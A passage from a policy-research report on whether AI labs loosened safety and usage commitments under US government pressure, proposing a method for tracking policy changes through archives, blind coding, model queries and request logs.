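So the government probably influenced the change as a customer. If no agency had wanted OpenAI's tools, the company would have had little reason to change that wording. Nothing public suggests that any agency made a contract or other benefit depend on the change, so on present evidence this influence was not political pressure.

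OpenAI loosened a military restriction, without announcing it, two years before Hegseth demanded "any lawful use". If another lab quietly made a similar deletion after his memorandum, a researcher would have to rule out the same commercial motive before concluding that the threat caused the change.

### Google's weapons pledge, February 2025

Google made its pledge because of pressure from its own staff. According to Fortune, thousands of employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, because they feared the military would use their technology for lethal purposes. Google then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

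On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list. In a blog post about the new principles, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, described a global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security.

Trump had returned to office 15 days before Google rewrote its principles. Large companies rarely make such changes that fast, but Google had known the election result for three months. It also had a lot to lose by displeasing the new administration, since the Justice Department was asking a court to make it sell its Chrome browser. Anticipatory compliance therefore passes two hoop tests: Google had a reason to please the government, and it removed something that a government keen on military AI would want removed.

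Passing these tests proves little, because the commercial explanation passes similar ones. OpenAI had dropped its own ban a year earlier, and Google already sold cloud services to the Pentagon. Because a rival was free to compete for defence work, Google had a reason to drop the pledge whoever was president. Hassabis and Manyika's emphasis on national security fits either explanation.

The breadth of the deletion is slightly more informative. Google removed the entire list, including promises not to build technologies likely to cause overall harm or to violate human rights. A company trying to please the Pentagon could have deleted only the lines on weapons and surveillance. Deleting everything suggests a little more strongly that Google wanted flexibility in general, though it may also have done so to make the military change less conspicuous.

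Unlike OpenAI's change, Google's came under an administration that was already reversing its predecessor's AI policy, so a political motive is more plausible. But Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule came 11 months later, and no official had publicly asked Google to drop the pledge. On the public evidence, a researcher should code anticipatory compliance as possible but unproven.

### Which records would settle each case

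Much of the evidence needed to decide between these explanations is probably inside the companies. The most useful records are those that we would expect to exist if one explanation were true but not if the others were.

| Case | Record to look for | Would point to pressure | Would point to another cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dated drafts of version 3.0 | The pause commitment disappears only after the talks turn hostile | A draft from before autumn 2025 already omits it |
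| | Board minutes and advice from the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Directors discuss the Pentagon's reaction to the framework | Directors discuss only competitors, security and testing |
| | Messages between the drafters and the Pentagon negotiators | A request to soften the framework to help the talks | The two groups had no contact about it |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Correspondence with DARPA and other agencies in 2023 | An agency makes a benefit depend on changing the public policy | OpenAI raises the problem itself |
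| | Legal advice on the old ban | Lawyers warn of a penalty for keeping it | Lawyers warn only that planned work would breach it |
| Google, February 2025 | First draft of the new principles | Work starts after the November 2024 election, with the new administration as a stated reason | Work starts well before the election |
| | Notes of meetings with the incoming administration | An official asks about the weapons pledge | The pledge never comes up |
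| | Sales records on defence contracts | No sign that the pledge was costing Google business | Staff name the pledge as the reason for lost bids |

Drafts of version 3.0 would come close to settling the dispute either way. If a draft from, say, June 2025 already lacked the pause commitment, the quarrel over usage restrictions could not have caused the deletion. If every draft until February 2026 kept the commitment, Karnofsky's account would be much less plausible.

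Drafts would help less in separating the effect of the political climate from that of Anthropic's own reasons, because both were present throughout 2025. The best records would be Karnofsky's original proposal and any discussion of what the company would do if Congress passed a strong law. A 2025 note to "keep the pause if federal rules look likely" would be strong evidence that the political climate mattered.

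DARPA's letters to OpenAI are government records, so a researcher could request them under the Freedom of Information Act without OpenAI's cooperation, though DARPA might redact them. To get board minutes or internal drafts, the researcher would normally need a court order or the company's consent.

The absence of an incriminating message would not prove much. An executive who softened a policy out of fear of the government might prefer to say so in a meeting, and lawyers often advise staff not to write such things down. Searching for such a message is a smoking-gun test, in the terms of the first table, so finding nothing only slightly lowers the odds that pressure caused the change.

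The Pentagon dispute could also have affected when Anthropic released version 3.0 without affecting its content. The company might have brought the date forward, delayed it, or kept to a schedule set weeks before. A launch calendar from January would show which happened, and it would reveal much less about the company than its board minutes would.

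## A protocol for tracking labs through the next episode

Reporters and researchers gathered most of the evidence on the Pentagon dispute after they knew how each lab had responded. A group that starts before the next threat can write down its predictions and collect baseline data without knowing the outcome. Three or four people could carry out the steps below, in order.

| Step | Question it answers | Error it guards against |
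|---|---|---|
| Register hypotheses and expected actions | What should each lab do with a threat, and without one? | Inventing the prediction after seeing the result |
| Archive documents daily | What did the text say on a given date? | Missing replaced files and short-lived edits |
| Log episodes from public sources | Who demanded what, and when could each lab have known? | Finding a threat to fit a change |
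| Code text changes without knowing their dates | Does the commitment bind more or less? | Seeing a weakening because one expects it |
| Query models on a fixed schedule | Did the model's behaviour change? | Missing a change behind an unchanged text |
| Compare with placebo dates | How often does this result appear without a threat? | Mistaking ordinary revision for a response |
| Trace the process behind each flagged change | Why did this lab make this change? | Mistaking a coincidence for a cause |

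### Preparing and collecting

Nobody can list the expected actions for an episode that hasn't begun, so the group should register a standing list every three months. The list covers what each lab is likely to do, which labs are exposed, which subjects will serve as comparisons and what counts as an episode. When a threat appears, the group adds a note within two days, before opening the archive. The note specifies the clauses at issue, the event window and the result that would count against the pressure hypothesis.

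Open Terms Archive captures labs' terms from a server in Bremen, so the group needs a US server to see American terms. The group should also hold ordinary customer accounts, because labs may announce changes only by email. Changes can also be hard to date. In its study of social media platforms, Open Terms Archive could not establish when LinkedIn changed its American privacy policy on using data to train AI, because LinkedIn did not announce the change even in the policy document.

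The log of episodes can use the eight-field coding sheet plus a field for the kind of intervention. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (2025) lists five kinds: hard governance, soft governance, investment, procurement and informal influence. A threat made through procurement will leave tender documents, while informal influence may leave no record.

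Each coder gets two versions of a passage in random order, with names and dates removed, and says which one binds the lab more. The set also includes passages from quiet months and on unrelated subjects. This blinding is stricter than in the blind recoding in Zhu's study, where the coders had to know which version was newer. Coders may still recognise a famous clause, so the group should ask them afterwards to guess the lab and the year. If they guess well, the blinding has failed. The group must wait until these codes are final to code whether the lab announced a change, because the announcement reveals the date.

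The model queries can follow the two-week schedule that Dai and colleagues used, but the group should score how useful the answers are as well as count refusals, because a downgraded request still gets an answer. In June 2026 Anthropic faced criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company would start telling users when it did so.

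Even when the date of a change in behaviour is known, the change may have several possible causes. In February 2025 OpenAI announced that its moderation would give priority to "intellectual freedom", and in July the Trump administration announced that it would buy only models that were "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". A fall in refusals that autumn could have been caused by either.

### A scale of verdicts

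The group should give a separate verdict for each lab and each commitment.

| Verdict | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| No change found | The archive is complete, and the texts, model queries and expected actions show nothing. A private concession remains possible. |
| Change found, cause unknown | Two coders agree on a material change, or a registered action is missing, but nothing links it to the demand or to another cause. |
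| Change explained by another cause | Dated records show that the lab decided before it could have known of the threat, or had another reason that was sufficient. |
| Change consistent with pressure | The change came after the threat and matches the demand, and the lab's commitments on comparison subjects did not move the same way. |
| Change probably due to pressure | All of that, plus one record or witness from inside the lab, or a reversal when the threat ended. |
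| Change attributable to pressure | Two independent pieces of evidence, at least one a dated document, show that the lab acted because of the penalty and would otherwise have kept the commitment. |

If a promise never appeared, its absence counts as the "change", and the dated document would be a draft of the promise. The scale doesn't include statistical tests because they compare groups of labs, and each verdict is about one lab.

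### An invented episode

Twelve labs have usage policies that ban using their models to monitor protests. On day 0, an interior ministry publicly threatens to revoke Lab A's export licence unless it drops the ban, and Lab A refuses. The group leaves Lab A out of the comparison. It has registered five of the other labs (B to F) as exposed and six (G to L) as less exposed. It has predicted that within 90 days more of the exposed labs than the less exposed ones will weaken their bans on monitoring protests, with no similar gap for their bans on fraud.

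The coders receive 96 pairs of passages, 24 of them from the 90 days after the threat. They find that three exposed labs (B, C and D) weakened their bans and no less exposed lab did. If the three changes were distributed among the labs at random, all three would be in the exposed group 6.1% of the time (10 of 165 combinations). The archive also covers nine earlier 90-day periods without a threat. In one of them, two exposed labs and no others weakened such a ban, but no period had three. The placebo p-value is therefore 1/10, the lowest possible with nine periods.

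Then the group traces each change.

- **Lab B** weakened its ban on day 33. Its model had already begun to refuse less between the query rounds of days 14 and 28, with refusals down 21 points on protest monitoring and 1 point on fraud. An employee supplies a memo from day 9 in which the lab's lawyers recommend loosening the ban to protect its licence. Separately, an auditor confirms that a draft from three weeks before the threat kept the ban in full.
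- **Lab C** is a false alarm. It weakened its ban on day 12, but the auditor holds a draft with the same wording from five weeks before the threat, when the lab was merging its rules for police customers.
- **Lab D** weakened its ban on day 71 and cites customer feedback. The group finds no records either way.
- **Lab E** changed neither its public policy nor its public model.
- **Lab F** had said it would extend its ban to cover journalists by day 60. It published its scheduled fraud rules on time, but not the extension.

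Without Lab C, two exposed labs remain. The chance that both would fall in the exposed group at random is 18%, and the placebo p-value rises to 2/10. That p-value is a little too high, because nobody traced the changes in the placebo periods to remove false alarms. The group still has to report that its prediction about exposed labs was not confirmed, although it is confident about Lab B.

| Lab | Verdict on day 180 | Verdict two years later |
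|---|---|---|
| B | Attributable to pressure | Unchanged |
| C | Explained by another cause | Unchanged |
| D | Consistent with pressure | Unchanged |
| E | No change found | Attributable to pressure |
| F | Cause unknown | Probably due to pressure |

Lab F publishes its extension in month 11, three weeks after the ministry withdraws the threat. The group changes its verdict on Lab E because of a lawsuit. In month 14 a court releases a contract from day 40 that exempts the ministry from the ban, an email in which the ministry ties Lab E's licence to that exemption, and the lab's earlier draft of the contract, which has no exemption. The group missed this concession for over a year, and more coding would not have found it sooner.

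The group shouldn't add Lab E to the statistics, even though doing so would bring the count back to three and the p-value back to 6.1%. No court opened the files of the less exposed labs, and some of them may have made private concessions too.

### Logs of government requests

Lab E's case would have been easy to judge if either side had kept a public log of requests. The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) comes closest to requiring one. "Jawboning" here means officials pressuring private companies into suppressing lawful speech. Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden introduced the bill in June, and the Senate Commerce Committee passed it on 16 September, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026).

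The JAWBONE Act would let people sue officials who try to coerce a broadcaster, online service or AI provider, even if the attempt fails. The sponsors' summary, *The JAWBONE Act* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), explains that successful coercion is hard to prove because companies say they acted independently and are reluctant to accuse the government. Agencies would also have to submit certain communications to a portal, where the public could read detailed summaries and Congress would have full access.

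As introduced, the bill would miss most of the pressure on safety commitments. Its log covers what officials tell a provider about expression, including the provider's policies on moderating it. *A New Bill Takes Aim at Government Pressure* (McKinney, 2026) describes these as communications "about user expression". The log would include an official's request that a lab stop its chatbot criticising a minister. It would probably not include the Pentagon's demands over Claude, because the bill excludes classified information and directions about an agency's own official use of an AI system. It would probably also omit the White House's request to keep new models from British testers, since access for testing isn't expression. The log records only messages from officials, so it would not show the lab's replies.

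A law written for this purpose would cover any request to change a safety framework, usage policy, contract term or testing practice, and would send classified requests to a congressional committee. Labs could keep matching logs without waiting for a law. Comparing an agency's log with a lab's gives an estimate of how many requests both left out. Suppose an agency logs 20 requests to a lab, the lab logs 15, and 12 appear in both. If the two logs are independent, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. Together the logs contain 23 different requests, so about two are missing from both. The estimate would be too low if both sides tended to leave out the same embarrassing requests, which seems likely.

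Labs now publish much less than this. Anthropic's report on government requests covers user data. It gives the number of national security requests for 2024 only as a range, 0 to 99, and after a one-year delay.

### Decision records and protected staff

The drafts that settled the cases of Labs B and C were available outside the companies because the labs had deposited them. For each policy revision, a lab would give an auditor a file containing the drafts, the names of those who approved them, the reasons, and a note of any contact with officials about the revision. The lab would publish only a hash of the file. The auditor would open the file if a tracker flagged the change, and anyone could use the hash to check that the lab had not altered the file since depositing it.

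Executives who know an auditor may read the file will write it with that reader in mind. Early drafts are harder to fake than a statement of reasons, provided the lab deposits them as it writes them.

Staff can supply information that a carefully written file leaves out. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but a report that managers shelved a ban on surveillance may not involve the kind of danger the law covers. A contract clause allowing staff to talk to the auditor about government requests would be clearer. Staff also need to be careful about drafting disclosures in a chatbot, which may keep a searchable copy. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes "reverse searches", in which police ask an AI company which user typed a particular prompt.

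### Warrant canaries

A lab that is afraid to report a government request could regularly state that it has received none, then drop the statement if one arrives. Internet companies have used such statements, called warrant canaries, to signal secret demands for user data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explains how they work in *What is a warrant canary?* US authorities can demand data with a national security letter, which usually comes with a gag order. Before receiving one, a company may truthfully publish, say twice a year, that it has received none. If a letter arrives, the company leaves the sentence out of its next report, and readers can infer that it may have received one. Apple once stated that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Schneier (2016) noted the disappearance of Reddit's canary that year in *Reddit's Warrant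 Canary Just Died*.

The legal theory behind warrant canaries is that the government may be able to order a company to keep quiet but not to lie. The First Amendment restricts compelled speech, and EFF knew of no court that had upheld compelled false speech, but it also knew of no case upholding a canary. *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, in the Yale Law Journal, concludes only that a challenge to a compelled false canary could succeed in certain circumstances. EFF advises companies to leave at least a few months between the period a report covers and its publication, so that a court has time to rule.

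For an AI lab, the sentence might read, "Between January and June, no government asked us to change our limits on surveillance or weapons." Most such requests carry no gag order, so the lab could legally disclose them, but a canary would let it signal a request without accusing anybody. The lab would rely less on the compelled-speech argument than it would under a gag order, but it would need more courage to remove the sentence, knowing that officials would see it disappear.

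The canary's wording has to be narrow and dated, because a lab that sells to the military gets requests all the time, and Anthropic could not now truthfully say that no government had ever asked it to change a policy. If a lab promises to report on every half-year, it can leave the statement out for one period and publish it again for a later one. But the lab's lawyers would still decide what "asked" means, and they might not count an official's remark that a ban was unhelpful.

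Disappearances are also ambiguous. When EFF joined a coalition to track canaries, it warned that readers may not notice a change or know what it means. Suppose that in a given half-year governments approach 10% of labs, 60% of those labs drop the sentence, and 5% of the others drop it because of a cautious lawyer or a redesigned page. Out of 1,000 reports, 60 would lack the sentence because of a request and 45 for some other reason. A missing sentence would then raise the probability of a request from 10% to 57%. That is enough to start an investigation but not to conclude that a request was made, and the disappearance would date any request only to within six months.

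### How labs could adapt to being tracked

Labs that know how the group measures them can change their documents to score better, most easily by making their commitments vaguer. If a lab replaces "we will test every model before release" with "we will test models as appropriate", the group records one weakening, but the lab can then test less and less without changing the text again. The group should therefore also record what share of each lab's commitments an outsider could check.

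A lab can also lower its silent revision rate by announcing trivial new commitments. If it leaves 20 of its 40 material changes unannounced, the rate is 50%. If it then adds 40 trivial commitments and lists each one in the changelog, the rate falls to 25%. Reporting a separate rate for changes to existing commitments prevents this.

A lab could also train its model to handle the exact requests in a published dataset, such as the one Dai and colleagues released for others to use. The group should keep half of its prompts private, replace some each year and send them all from ordinary paid accounts.

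The response to tracking that is hardest to detect is a lab deciding not to publish a promise because trackers would hold the lab to it. Tracking could then reduce the number of new commitments, and the trackers might wrongly blame the government for the decline. One remedy is to archive commitments on every subject but publicise results for only half of the subjects, chosen at random. If new commitments decline only on the publicised subjects, publicity is the more likely cause.

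Officials can adapt too. A public log of written requests would give them a reason to ask in person instead and let the company decide whether to mention it.

### Pressure on the trackers

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal fight with Elon Musk. The recipients included the Midas Project, which runs the AI Policy Watchtower, and Encode. Encode had three full-time employees, had worked on SB 53, and had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

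Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy served him at home while the bill was still under debate. He said Musk had not funded Encode or ever spoken to it, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said neither he nor his organisation was involved in the case, and that OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee they had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

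Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied the accusation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He said subpoenas were a routine way to learn who was funding groups that had sided with Musk, and whether those groups were coordinating with OpenAI's competitors. The deputy was working for the law firm's usual delivery service and had phoned ahead. Kwon added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only proposed ways to harmonise it with other standards.

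Kwon also published the requests, and *OpenAI #15*, a hostile commentary by thezvi, reproduces them in full. Several of the nine sent to Encode concern Musk, Meta or a bid for OpenAI, which fits Kwon's explanation. The seventh covers "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", whether or not they have any link to Musk. Kwon replied that lawyers normally start with "all" and negotiate down from there. That is common practice, but it doesn't explain why a case about Musk needed a separate request about the bill. The published texts do not settle whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone.

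A group that tracks labs has to plan for legal demands for its records, whatever the motive, and these could come from a government as easily as from a company. Johnston's account suggests that the greatest danger is losing sources, because employees won't talk to the group if they fear a court will make it reveal its contacts. Abdalla notes that governments can obtain from AI companies only the data that the companies keep and can link to a user. The same applies to the group, so it should decide which messages it will delete, and how soon. It has to decide before any dispute begins, since destroying records after a subpoena arrives can be an offence.

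The group should also find a lawyer before it needs one, publish its funders, and keep a copy of the archive with an institution in another country. Staying out of lawsuits and campaigns about the labs would give opponents less reason to demand its files. Encode and the Midas Project were advocates as well as observers, and Kwon cited their advocacy to justify the subpoenas. Critics could also use the group's mistakes against it, so it should correct them in public, as Zhu promises to do for any code that a developer shows to be wrong.
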